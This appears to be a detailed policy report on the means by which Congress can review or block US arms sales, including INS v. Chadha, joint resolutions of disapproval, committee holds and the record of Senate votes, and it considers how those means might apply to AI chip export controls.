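Congress can still stop a sale until the buyer receives the weapons, which may be years later. It can pass a separate bill or add a restriction to a spending bill, as long as the text expressly prohibits the sale or delivery. The president can veto either bill. If Congress stops a sale after the buyer has signed, the United States may owe money for breaking the contract and will probably damage its relations with the buyer.

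Two provisions help Congress track government sales after the review period. If the chair and the senior minority member of either committee jointly ask, the executive must give 30 days' notice before it ships the weapons. The executive must also report to the committees at least 45 days before delivery if it has upgraded the technology since the original notice. A sufficiently expensive upgrade needs a new notice and a new review, as if it were a separate sale. In July 2026, for instance, the State Department notified Congress of changes to a munitions package for Canadian drones that it had first described in September 2023.

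### The emergency waiver

The president can skip the review period by stating in the formal notice that "an emergency exists which requires such sale in the national security interests" of the United States. The U.S. Code then requires the notice to include a detailed justification that describes the emergency that makes an immediate sale necessary and discusses the national security interests involved. Congress added the requirement for a written justification in 1979.

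The waiver provision doesn't define an emergency, and nobody outside the executive has to agree that one exists. Congress still receives the notice, but the executive can issue the offer or licence at once. In practice the Secretary of State determines that an emergency exists, and secretaries under both parties have done so.

The Foreign Assistance Act lets the president set aside the AECA's requirements for up to $750 million in cash arms sales a year, and no more than $500 million for any one country. Before using this authority, the president must determine that the sale is "vital" to US security interests, consult the foreign affairs and appropriations committees of both chambers, and give them a written policy justification.

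## Why can Congress not block a sale by its own vote alone?

From the end of 1974 until 1983, a majority in each chamber could, on paper, cancel an arms sale by adopting a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but do not send to the president. This was a legislative veto, a power that lets one or both chambers, or a committee, cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. Congress had written such vetoes into nearly 200 laws. The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, made them all unenforceable.

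### The deportation case

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States in 1966 to study. His visa expired in 1972, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began deportation proceedings the next year. Chadha admitted overstaying but asked to remain. The Attorney General could suspend the deportation of someone who had lived in the country for seven years, had good moral character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge found that Chadha met these conditions.

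The Attorney General had to report each suspension to Congress, and either chamber could cancel it by passing a resolution before the end of the following session. On December 12, 1975, a week before time ran out, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people. The House passed it four days later without a debate, a recorded vote or a printed text. Eilberg said only that a committee had reviewed 340 cases and thought these six didn't meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. Some members may not have understood what they were voting for. When Eilberg proposed a similar resolution a year earlier, a colleague asked whether it confirmed what the Attorney General intended to do, and Eilberg largely agreed, although the resolution did the opposite.

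The immigration judge then ordered Chadha's deportation, and Chadha went to court. The INS agreed with him that the veto was unconstitutional, so the House and Senate joined the case to defend it.

### The majority's reasoning

Chadha won by 7 to 2. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, started from the two requirements for making federal law, passage by both chambers (bicameralism) and presentment to the president. At the Constitutional Convention, James Madison warned that Congress might avoid the president's veto by calling a bill something else, so the delegates extended presentment to every "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs the agreement of both chambers.

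Burger therefore judged whether the House's veto was legislation by its effect, asking whether it had changed the legal rights, duties or relations of people outside Congress. It had, because Chadha could stay in the country before the vote and had to leave after it. Without the veto clause, Congress could have forced the Attorney General to deport him only by passing a law, if at all. Burger added that the Constitution lists the few occasions on which one chamber can bind others by itself, such as when the Senate rejects an appointment or a treaty, and that cancelling the suspension of a deportation isn't among them.

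The Attorney General had also changed Chadha's legal position without a vote in Congress. Burger answered that an official using delegated power has to stay within the limits of the law that delegated it, and that courts can enforce those limits. Even if Congress dislikes how the official uses the power, it has to accept the delegation "until that delegation is legislatively altered or revoked". This part of the ruling matters most for arms and chips, because once Congress has authorized the executive to approve exports, it needs a new law to take back even one approval.

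Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the House had acted like a court by deciding whether a particular person met a legal standard. Congress might have kept its veto over arms sales under that reasoning, since a sale to a foreign government is a question of policy. But the majority's reasoning applied to every legislative veto, including the AECA's. Two weeks later, the justices also struck down one that required both chambers to object, according to Mortsolf's *Revisiting the Legislative Veto Issue* (1986).

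### Justice White's dissent

Justice Byron White thought the ruling would leave Congress with two bad options. It could try to write laws detailed enough to cover every case, or it could give the executive broad powers without a practical way to check how officials used them. White named arms sales and nuclear exports among the disputes that legislative vetoes had resolved, and pointed out that presidents had often accepted the vetoes in return for more authority. (Burger noted that 11 presidents, from Wilson to Reagan, had at some point called them unconstitutional.)

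White also argued that the one-house veto respected the purpose of presentment and bicameralism, which is to prevent changes in the law unless the House, the Senate and the president all agree. Chadha was deportable by law. He could stay only if the executive recommended it and neither chamber objected, so each of the three had as much power as over an ordinary bill. Burger replied that Congress can't enact an executive proposal "by mere silence".

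This is a strong argument for the one-house veto, but it fits arms sales less well. Under the AECA, both chambers had to object to block a sale, so a sale could go ahead with the support of the president and only one chamber. White conceded that a two-house veto "may present a different question".

White also noted that, oddly, the ruling apparently let Congress give a veto over suspended deportations to an independent agency, or even to private citizens, but not keep one for itself.

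### The 1986 amendment

At first nobody knew how much of the AECA had survived. Mortsolf quotes Senator Robert Byrd, who said that if courts could separate the veto from the rest of the law, the president could now make any arms sale, but if they couldn't, the whole law was invalid and the president could make none. No court decided the question. Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam told senators in July 1983 that the executive would still report sales and observe the waiting periods, and both branches carried on as if the rest of the law were valid.

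Congress amended the AECA in February 1986 with *Public Law 99-247* (1986). The old text let Congress stop a government sale if it "adopts a concurrent resolution stating that it objects to" the sale. The new text requires that it "enacts a joint resolution prohibiting" the sale. This change let presidents veto attempts to block their own sales. Senator Alan Cranston, the sponsor, called it "really a one-word change in law", and the administration had "no objection", according to Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1986).

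Congress had never blocked a sale under the old rule either, so it's easy to exaggerate what it lost. It came closest in 1981, when Reagan proposed selling radar planes and other equipment to Saudi Arabia. The House voted 301 to 111 against the sale, but the Senate supported it by 52 to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022). Opponents needed three more senators to block the sale. Under the present rule, they would have needed 19 more to override a veto. The change probably affects bargaining too, since a president who needs only 34 senators can ignore more of the others.

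### How many votes each rule requires

The table assumes the president wants the sale, every member votes, the vice president breaks Senate ties in the president's favour, and special rules prevent a filibuster.

| Rule | Votes needed to stop the sale | If Congress never votes |
|---|---|---|
| One-house veto (unconstitutional since 1983) | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate | The sale proceeds |
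| Two-house veto (unconstitutional since 1983) | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate | The sale proceeds |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | The sale proceeds |
| Required approval by joint resolution | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate, voting no | The sale stops |

Under the present rule, 146 representatives can save a sale even if every senator opposes it. In 1986, when Congress tried to block a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, 34 senators, the minimum needed, saved it.

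A rule that a sale needs Congress's approval lets a majority in either house block the sale, as did the one-house veto that the Supreme Court struck down. The approval rule is lawful because nobody's legal position changes if Congress does nothing, and Congress can approve a sale only by passing a law that the president signs. The main difference is that if Congress never votes, the sale is blocked under the approval rule but would go ahead under a one-house veto.

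Congress also needs to reach a vote in time, but each chamber controls its own rules and can set aside the special procedures for doing so that an earlier Congress wrote into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* records that the House suspended the AECA's procedures for the remainder of the 116th Congress, which sat in 2019 and 2020.

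### Requiring Congress to approve a sale

After *Chadha*, Byrd proposed that arms sales worth $200 million or more should need a joint resolution of approval within 30 days. In *Made in the U.S.A*, Giroti (2026) argues for a similar requirement for at least the riskiest sales. Two bills from 2021 would have put such a requirement into law. Giroti argues that the Constitution gives Congress most of the authority over arms exports, and that approval is the most important point of control because weapons are hard to track or recover once they leave the country.

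The Reagan administration had three objections to Byrd's bill. It said the president would no longer be able to use arms sales in diplomacy with confidence, because Congress might reject a sale the president had offered. It also said that sales would take too long, and that Congress was unlikely to find time for the 15 or 20 votes a year the bill would require. The first objection is a real drawback, but the bill's supporters wanted presidents to be less free to promise weapons.

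Some history supports the third objection, because Congress had already tried voting on individual deportations. Under a 1924 law, a deportable person could stay only if Congress passed a private bill for them. Representative Martin Dies complained in 1937 that the House had spent five and a half hours on four such bills without finishing any. In 1948 Congress let the Attorney General suspend more deportations, but only if both chambers approved each one. The next year the House Judiciary Committee reported that this was "not workable", since it had to deal with thousands of cases a year.

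Fifteen or 20 arms sales are much easier to manage than thousands of deportations, which suggests that an approval rule for chips would have to keep the number of votes small. Congress couldn't vote on each of the tens of thousands of export licences that BIS handles in a year. It could vote on whether Nvidia may sell a particular chip in China, or on how many it may sell there each year, and leave decisions about individual buyers to BIS.

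### Nuclear cooperation agreements

US law already uses both approval and disapproval for nuclear exports. Before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country, the United States generally needs a cooperation agreement with that country's government. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 let Congress reject a proposed agreement by concurrent resolution, a method that *Chadha* later ruled out.

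Congress replaced that veto in 1985 with two procedures. If an agreement meets all the legal conditions meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. If the president has exempted the agreement from any of those conditions, it takes effect only if Congress approves it. The 90-day period is longer than the AECA's 15 or 30 calendar days, and it pauses during long recesses.

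The procedure for exceptions has not prevented important agreements. India had tested nuclear weapons and had not opened all its nuclear sites to international inspection, so its agreement needed approval from Congress, which approved it in 2008 by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. Congress has never blocked an agreement with a joint resolution of disapproval, but it has imposed conditions. In 1985 it let an agreement with China take effect but barred nuclear exports until the president certified, among other things, that China had given assurances about nonproliferation, which no president did until 1998.

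This design would suit chips fairly well. Congress could set standard terms for exports, let BIS license sales that met them, and require a vote before the executive waived any. But nuclear agreements are rare and last for decades, whereas chipmakers release new products every year or two. Congress would have to update the terms often or let BIS do it, and BIS could then loosen them to avoid a vote.

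### Waiting periods and the Congressional Review Act

Under *Chadha*, Congress can still require the executive to report a decision and wait before acting on it. The Supreme Court had accepted such an arrangement in 1941, for rules of procedure in the federal courts. Congress used one effectively in 1973, when it delayed proposed rules of evidence and then rewrote them. But the judiciary had drafted those rules, so Congress was not overturning a decision the president wanted. Justice White objected that, even with a waiting period, Congress has to pass a new law to stop a decision, so it can't be certain of checking the power it has given away.

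The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is a larger-scale test of the idea. It lets a simple majority in the Senate pass a joint resolution of disapproval without a filibuster. Congress used it successfully once in 2001, 15 times in 2017, once in 2018, three times in 2021 and at least 16 times in 2025.

Every successful resolution under the Congressional Review Act overturned a decision by officials from an earlier administration of the other party, and the new president was glad to sign. Four of the five years with successful resolutions followed a change of party in the White House, and in the fifth, 2018, the president who had taken office in 2017 was still serving. Rules issued near the end of one Congress are especially exposed, because the act gives the next Congress a fresh chance to review them. Obama, Trump and Biden vetoed resolutions against rules they supported, and Congress did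 not override any of those vetoes.

Disapproval by joint resolution is a poor way to stop a president who is still in office, though it works well when a new president and Congress want to clear away a predecessor's policies. That delay is a particular problem for exports, because a new administration can repeal a regulation but can't recover chips that were shipped two years earlier. The Congressional Review Act also excludes rules that apply only to particular parties, so Congress couldn't use it against a single export licence.

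Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to overturn old decisions that an agency never reported to it. A 2018 resolution cancelled 2013 guidance on car loans after GAO concluded that the guidance was a rule and should have gone to Congress. GAO reached a similar conclusion about the Commerce Department's 2025 press release, so Congress could use the same process against it, but the president whose administration issued the release could veto any resolution.

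### Expiry dates

Burger noted that Congress can also limit how long a power lasts. Madison told the Constitutional Convention that Congress would probably pass temporary laws where a policy was doubtful, so that it wouldn't have to repeal them. If a power has an expiry date, a president who wants to keep it has to persuade both chambers to renew it, while opponents only have to prevent a vote.

The effect of an expiry date on exports depends on which power expires. A company may generally export a product unless the government restricts it, so chipmakers could sell more freely if BIS's power to require licences lapsed. If Congress wanted exports to stay blocked when it didn't act, it would have to ban them by law and put the expiry date on the executive's power to grant exceptions.

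Even then, the executive may find another source of authority. The previous law on civilian exports expired in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force until 2018 by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. Most members of Congress probably welcomed this, but it shows that an expiry date may accomplish little while other laws give the president similar powers. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Congress could once end a declared emergency by concurrent resolution, but it lost that power in *Chadha* too.

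### Spending limits and must-pass bills

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular task. For example, federal law lets people who have lost the right to own a gun apply to get it back. But from 1992 Congress barred the responsible bureau from spending anything on individual applications, which stopped the programme for more than 30 years. A similar clause could stop BIS from processing licences for a given chip, and because the chip would still need a licence, nobody could export it legally. The clause would need careful wording, because in 2025 the Justice Department took the gun applications away from the bureau, so that the spending ban no longer applied.

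A spending limit also has to become law, but it is usually part of a bill that the president needs. A president risks little by vetoing a resolution about one sale, but would find it much harder to veto the annual defense bill or the funding for several departments.

Congress has changed export policy this way before. Khawam cites the defense bill for fiscal year 1999, which moved control of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department in response to fears about technology reaching China. President Clinton objected to the satellite provisions but signed the bill.

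The executive can also fight such a clause before the bill reaches the president. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China, passed the Senate as part of a defense bill. Negotiators dropped it from the final version after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. A must-pass bill is probably still the best way for Congress to impose a lasting rule on an unwilling president. It is much less useful for blocking a single sale, because the next such bill may be many months away when a 30-day review period begins.

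### Why committee vetoes survived

The least formal kind of legislative veto, committee approval, has lasted best. Louis Fisher, a political scientist who spent decades at the Congressional Research Service, found that Congress enacted more than 400 new legislative vetoes between *Chadha* and 2005. Most required an agency to get a committee's approval for actions such as moving money between programmes. These clauses are plainly unenforceable under Burger's reasoning, and presidents often say so when they sign the bills.

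Agencies usually comply anyway, and Fisher's account of a dispute over NASA shows why. In 1984 Reagan signed a spending bill that let NASA exceed certain spending caps if the appropriations committees agreed, but announced that the administration would treat such clauses as having no legal force. The House Appropriations Committee responded by proposing to remove both the clause and NASA's permission to exceed the caps, so NASA would have needed a new law each time it wanted to exceed one. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, then promised the committees in writing that it would not exceed the caps without their approval.

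Both sides preferred this arrangement to the lawful alternative. NASA got flexibility, and the committees kept control without passing a bill. The promise had no legal force, but NASA had reason to keep it because it would need money from the same committees the next year. Committee vetoes survived even though, as White noted, presidents had regularly denounced them while accepting vetoes by a whole chamber.

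Holds on arms sales depend on a similar bargain. Khawam thinks a law making holds binding could raise constitutional problems, which seems right after *Chadha*. But committees have less influence over a department that isn't worried about its budget or future legislation.

### The objection from the president's foreign affairs powers

Some people object to congressional review of exports even when Congress follows the correct procedure, because they think foreign policy belongs to the president, who commands the armed forces, negotiates treaties and receives ambassadors under Article II of the Constitution. When President Ford vetoed an arms-export bill in May 1976, he complained that it would "involve the Congress directly in the performance of Executive functions". David Sacks objected to the AI OVERWATCH Act on similar grounds, replying "Correct" when someone on social media described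 the bill as an assault on presidential authority.

The usual reply is that the president has no independent power over exports to protect, only what Congress has delegated from its own power over foreign commerce. For government-to-government arms sales, Mortsolf adds Congress's power to dispose of federal property as a second source of authority. Chips belong to the companies that sell them, so only the commerce power applies to their sale.

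*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on such conflicts. President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he lacked the authority. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out the framework that courts still use. The president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed will. When Congress has neither approved nor forbidden the action, the president's power is uncertain and may depend on the circumstances.

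The president's legal authority is strongest when BIS grants an H200 licence under existing law. It would be weakest if Congress then enacted a joint resolution against the sale, and the president could go ahead only by showing that the Constitution gives the president exclusive control over the matter.

Presidents sometimes succeed in showing this. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel listed as their birthplace on their passports, because only the president may decide which governments the United States recognizes. But it's hard to see an equivalent power over a company's sale of computer chips. Defenders of presidential authority often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, a 1936 arms export case with sweeping language about the president's role in foreign affairs. But Congress had passed a law authorizing President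 Roosevelt to ban those sales, as Jackson pointed out in *Youngstown*.

The objection would be stronger if Congress tried to control diplomacy, for instance by ordering the president to offer China a particular deal. A resolution that stops a shipment limits what the president can promise but leaves the negotiations to the executive.

Khawam notes that no court has ever struck down the AECA's joint-resolution procedure. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Congress has never used the procedure to block a sale, so companies and presidents have had little reason to challenge it.

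## What happened when Congress voted on arms sales?

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since 1974, and none has blocked an arms sale. The Congressional Research Service has listed every one it could find up to March 30, 2022, and what happened to each. The list contains 172 concurrent resolutions, the kind that *Chadha* made useless, and 102 joint resolutions. Roll Call's *Sanders’ effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026) gives a later count of 127 joint resolutions, probably excluding those from 2025 and 2026.

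Adding up the outcomes in the 2022 list gives these totals:

| What happened by March 30, 2022 | Number of resolutions |
|---|---|
| Members introduced it | 274 |
| It reached a floor vote, including votes on taking it away from a committee | 38 |
| It passed at least one chamber | 27 |
| It passed both chambers | 6 |
| The president vetoed it | 5 |
| The president signed it | 1 |
| It blocked a sale | 0 |

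The first number is higher than the number of sales Congress has challenged, because members often introduced several resolutions against the same sale. In September 1976 alone, House members introduced five against one sale to Saudi Arabia. The number of votes is also inflated, because 22 of the 38 resolutions belonged to one package in 2019, when senators objected to sales that the executive had pushed through by declaring an emergency.

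Most resolutions never got out of committee. Committees released only three of the 172 concurrent resolutions. In the House, which has no special procedure for bypassing its committee, no resolution introduced by a representative reached the floor between 1986 and March 2022. The few resolutions the House voted on in those years had already passed the Senate.

### The radar planes for Saudi Arabia, 1981

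In 1981 President Reagan wanted to sell Saudi Arabia AWACS aircraft, which carry a large radar that can track other planes over a wide area. The package also included refuelling aircraft, Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, and extra fuel tanks for F-15 fighters the Saudis had already ordered. Three years earlier, the Senate had voted 54 to 44 against a resolution on aircraft sales to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel.

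Opponents in the House introduced their first resolution in March 1981, when the plan covered only the missiles and the F-15 equipment. The main resolutions followed on October 1. Congress could still block the sale by concurrent resolution, which Reagan could not veto.

The House voted 301 to 111 against the sale on October 14. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also recommended blocking it, so the sale depended on the full Senate. Before the Senate voted on October 28, Reagan gave Congress written commitments about the sale. The Senate rejected the resolution to block it by 52 to 48.

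The commitments were probably a response to the threat of defeat. Reagan had lost the House by a wide margin and needed to keep only one chamber. It's harder to say whether the commitments changed the result. Three more votes would have blocked the sale, so they needed to persuade only a few senators, but Reagan was a new president whose party controlled the Senate, and he had other ways to win those senators over.

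Congress later gave the promises some legal force. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 1985 law required the president to certify, before the planes were delivered, that the 1981 commitments had been met. This was a real condition on the sale, but it left the president to judge whether he had kept his own promises.

### The delay for Jordan, 1985

The only resolution that became law concerned a large arms sale to Jordan. A senator introduced it on October 24, 1985, the Senate passed it 97 to 1, and the House agreed by voice vote. Reagan signed it and postponed the sale until at least early 1986.

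The delay is the easiest concession in this record to credit to Congress, because Congress wrote it into law. But the president had little to gain from a veto after a 97 to 1 vote, since the Senate could easily have overridden it. The Congressional Research Service still counts no blocked sales in the record, because the resolution led to a postponement.

### The missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1986

The present rule took effect in February 1986 and faced its first serious test two months later. On April 8, Reagan formally proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile.

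Members of both chambers introduced resolutions the next day. The Senate passed its version on May 6 by 73 to 22. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so at least 26 of them must have voted against their own president. On May 7 the House passed its own resolution by 356 to 62, then approved the Senate's text by voice vote and sent it to Reagan. Congress finished with one day left in the 30-day review period.

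Reagan vetoed the resolution on May 21. He wrote to Robert Dole, the Senate majority leader, the same day to say he would take the Stingers out of the sale. On June 5 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the 67 needed. Saudi Arabia got the Sidewinders and Harpoons but not the Stingers.

At least seven senators who had voted to block the original package must have changed sides, since 73 had supported the resolution and only 66 supported the override. The House majority in May had been far above two-thirds. If Reagan hadn't given up the Stingers, he might well have lost the whole sale. He may also have won some votes by persuading senators personally or appealing to party loyalty, so the concession may not explain every switch. But it is very hard to explain why he made it on the day of the veto without reference to the votes in Congress.

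In 1989, both chambers passed a resolution against exporting technology for the FS-X, a fighter aircraft that the United States and Japan planned to develop together. The House vote was 241 to 168, and the Senate didn't record its members' votes. The president vetoed the resolution, and the Senate again fell one vote short of overriding the veto, with the same count of 66 to 34.

### Senate votes since 2016

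After 1989, no resolution on the Congressional Research Service list reached a floor vote for more than 26 years, and nobody introduced one between October 1992 and July 2006. Votes resumed in 2016, usually on a senator's motion to take a resolution away from the Foreign Relations Committee.

The table lists some of these votes. In 2016 and 2018, senators voted on whether to table (set aside) the motion. Votes to set it aside appear in the table as votes against blocking the sale.

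| Year | Buyer and weapons | For blocking | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Pakistan, F-16 fighters | 24 | 71 |
| 2016 | Saudi Arabia, tanks and other equipment | 27 | 71 |
| 2017 | Saudi Arabia, precision-guided munitions | 47 | 53 |
| 2018 | Bahrain | 21 | 77 |
| 2019 | Bahrain | 43 | 56 |
| 2019 | Qatar | 42 | 57 |
| 2019 | Emergency sales, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | 51 to 53 | 45 |
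| 2020 | United Arab Emirates, armed drones and munitions | 46 | 50 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates, F-35 fighters | 47 | 49 |
| 2021 | Saudi Arabia | 30 | 67 |
| 2022 | Egypt | 19 | 80 |
| 2025 | Qatar, drones, bombs and missiles | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | United Arab Emirates, helicopters and other equipment | 39 | 56 |
| 2026 | Israel, armoured bulldozers | 40 | 59 |
| 2026 | Israel, 1,000-pound bombs | 36 | 63 |

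Opponents of a sale won a Senate majority only in 2019, and President Trump vetoed the three resolutions that also passed the House. Even then, they had at most 53 votes in the Senate, far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

On December 9, 2020, the sale of F-35s, the most advanced fighter the United States exports, survived by two votes. The drone sale, which also included equipment for hunting submarines, survived by four. Even if the motions had succeeded, both chambers would still have had to pass the resolutions and override a likely veto from Trump, who was in his last weeks in office.

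Senate opposition to arms sales to Saudi Arabia has shifted quickly. Only 27 senators voted to block a sale in 2016, but 47 did in 2017, and 53 opposed some of the emergency sales in 2019. By 2021, with a Democrat in the White House, the number had fallen to 30. The weapons and circumstances also differed, so the change in party can't explain the whole shift. Still, a senator's willingness to block a sale seems to depend partly on who is proposing it.

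### Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, June 2025

The Senate voted on two arms sales to Gulf states on June 11, 2025. One was a $1.9 billion package of Predator drones, 500-pound bombs and Hellfire missiles for Qatar. The other, worth $1.3 billion, included Chinook helicopters for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The debate in the Congressional Record's *Motion to Discharge--S.J. Res. 54* was largely about a luxury jet, a cryptocurrency company and AI chips rather than the arms.

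Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, accused Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) of paying the president "tribute". Qatar was giving the US government a jet that Trump planned to take with him to his presidential library. In the UAE's case, Senator Chris Van Hollen described a deal involving a stablecoin issued by a company that the Trump family mostly owned. A stablecoin is a digital currency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. MGX, an Emirati investment firm, announced that it would use the company's stablecoin to invest $2 billion in a cryptocurrency exchange. The issuer can earn interest on the dollars that buyers hand over. Senator Jeff Merkley put that interest at $80 million a year, assuming a 4 percent rate.

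Van Hollen said that about two weeks later, the administration agreed to let the UAE have advanced AI chips that the Biden administration had restricted for fear they would reach China. He pointed out that the chairman of MGX also chaired G42, the Emirati company that would benefit from the chip deal.

Republicans rejected the accusation. Tim Scott of South Carolina said there was no clear evidence that anyone had broken a law. Jim Risch, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the resolutions weren't really about arms sales. He said that Qatar hosts the largest US base in the Middle East and that Emirati forces had fought alongside Americans in Afghanistan.

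Risch had a point, and Murphy partly conceded it by calling the resolutions "imperfect vehicles". Murphy considered both countries important partners and wanted only to suspend normal business with them. But Congress had no vote on the chip deal, so senators who objected to it had to vote on helicopters instead, even though blocking the helicopters would not have stopped the chips.

Both motions failed 39 to 56. Five Democrats voted against them, and no Republican voted in favour, although Rand Paul of Kentucky voted "present". Some Republicans had earlier raised concerns about Emirati access to AI technology. In a July 2024 letter that Van Hollen put into the record, two Republican House committee chairmen asked the Biden administration for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before Microsoft sent the company sensitive technology. They also argued that Congress had to be involved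 in setting the conditions for sending key American AI systems abroad.

### Israel, 2024 to 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has forced several votes on weapons for Israel. None of the resolutions from an effort he began in September 2024 got more than 19 votes, according to Roll Call. In a July 2025 vote, 23 Democrats joined him.

On April 15, 2026, the Senate voted 40 to 59 against a motion to block a $295 million sale of Caterpillar D9 bulldozers to Israel, and 36 to 63 against a motion to block a $151.8 million sale of 1,000-pound bombs (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2026). Support for such motions had roughly doubled since 2024. Sanders told the Senate that Israel had used such bulldozers to demolish Palestinian homes and such bombs to kill civilians in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran.

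Some of the new support came from senators who stressed their loyalty to Israel. Mark Kelly of Arizona said he would never abandon Israel. But he said its actions in Lebanon and the West Bank had damaged the prospects for peace, and that the bulldozers could level more homes (Congressional Record (2026)). Risch replied that refusing the weapons would suggest the United States was ready to desert an ally under attack from Iran.

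The Iran war explains part of the increase but not all of the disagreement. On the same day, 47 senators voted to end US involvement in the war, more than voted for either arms resolution. Chris Coons of Delaware voted to end US involvement but opposed both of Sanders's motions. In a statement quoted in Arab News' *Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel*, he said his votes neither endorsed the Israeli government's actions nor abandoned Israel.

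Coons did support a milder measure on September 29, 2026. Brought under a different law, the Foreign Assistance Act, it would have requested information about Israel's human rights practices. It failed 47 to 51, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Senators who won't stop a weapons shipment may still be willing to demand information about the buyer's conduct.

The April votes also came late. Legis1 reports that the executive had used its emergency powers to authorize the bulldozer sale in February 2025, 14 months before senators voted, and that both the bulldozer and bomb sales skipped the usual review.

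### What a losing vote can change

The clearest defence of these votes is that they record each senator's position. Rachel Stohl, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called one failed vote on a Saudi sale during the war in Yemen "a remarkable achievement" because Congress rarely criticizes a sale to a close partner in public. Some senators vote with this in mind. Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in a statement from his office (2026) that approving the weapons for Israel would look like approval of the war against Iran.

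The vote creates a public record that voters can use at the next election, and a foreign government can see its support in Congress shrinking. But the record doesn't change what the buyer receives. In its accounts of the 2017 and 2020 votes, the Congressional Research Service doesn't mention the executive removing any items or adding any conditions afterwards.

In 2016 Pakistan did not get the eight F-16s that a Senate resolution had tried to block, but the vote was probably not the reason. The State Department had offered Pakistan the aircraft, and Pakistan expected to buy them partly with American military aid. In March, the Senate voted 71 to 24 to set aside the resolution. Congress had far more influence over the subsidy than over the sale. Members objected to using aid money, and in May the State Department said it had told Pakistan to pay with its own funds. Pakistan didn't accept the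 offer before it expired later that month.

Reagan made his concessions under much greater pressure. In 1981 he was three Senate votes from losing the radar plane sale, and in 1986 he was one vote from losing the missile sale even after removing the Stingers from it. In 2025 and 2026, Sanders and Murphy never had more than 40 votes. They had no Republican support and the president was certain to use his veto, so the executive did not need to offer them anything.

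Counting votes may still understate what Congress achieves. The Congressional Research Service believes strong opposition during consultations has changed the timing and contents of some sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from formally proposing others. That is plausible, since a president has little reason to start a public fight over a sale that could be changed quietly. But it's difficult to test, because when the executive drops a sale during consultations, it sends Congress no formal notice and nobody has a reason to introduce a resolution.

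## Do committee holds constrain arms sales, and what happens when the executive ignores them?

Some arms sales wait for years because one member of Congress objects, even though no law requires the executive to wait. The chairs and senior minority members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee can each place such a hold. One congressional source told Defense News (2020) that "nothing moves in this process" until all four offices agree. As long as the executive respects the custom, one minority-party member can stop a sale that Congress could otherwise block only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

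### Why the executive usually waits

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks the custom has lasted because both branches gain from it. Executive officials keep disputes over a sale private and avoid provoking Congress into passing stricter laws. After the executive overrode the committees in 2019, for instance, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency waiver. Committee leaders get a say over sales without having to win a vote on each one.

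A hold's effect probably also depends on how many members of Congress support it, since a president whose veto is sure to survive has less reason to negotiate with the committees. The executive's different treatment of holds on sales to Turkey and Saudi Arabia fits this explanation, although two cases can't prove it.

### The freeze on Turkey

In 2017 Turkey, a NATO member, decided to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared the system would collect information about the F-35, a stealth fighter Turkey was also due to receive. Representative Eliot Engel refused to clear major arms sales to Turkey from mid-2018, and Senator Jim Risch did the same after the S-400 arrived in July 2019. Congress had last cut off arms to Turkey in 1975, with a three-year embargo. This time a few committee leaders blocked the sales without a vote, and the public found out only when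 Defense News reported it in August 2020, about two years after the freeze began.

The freeze held up work on Turkey's F-16 fighters and export licences for helicopter engines. Turkey needed the engines for 30 attack helicopters that it had agreed to sell to Pakistan for $1.5 billion. It began developing a replacement engine. But American companies kept delivering under older contracts, and the committees had no say over sales too small to require notice to Congress. Representative Michael McCaul also cleared some sales that supported NATO operations.

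The Trump administration forced through arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2019, but it only lobbied for individual Turkish deals. One anonymous congressional source told Defense News that on Turkey the president "could very easily lose a veto override vote", though this was a guess, since no such vote took place. Still, opposition to the Turkish sales came from both parties and both chambers, whereas opponents of the Saudi sales never had more than 53 senators.

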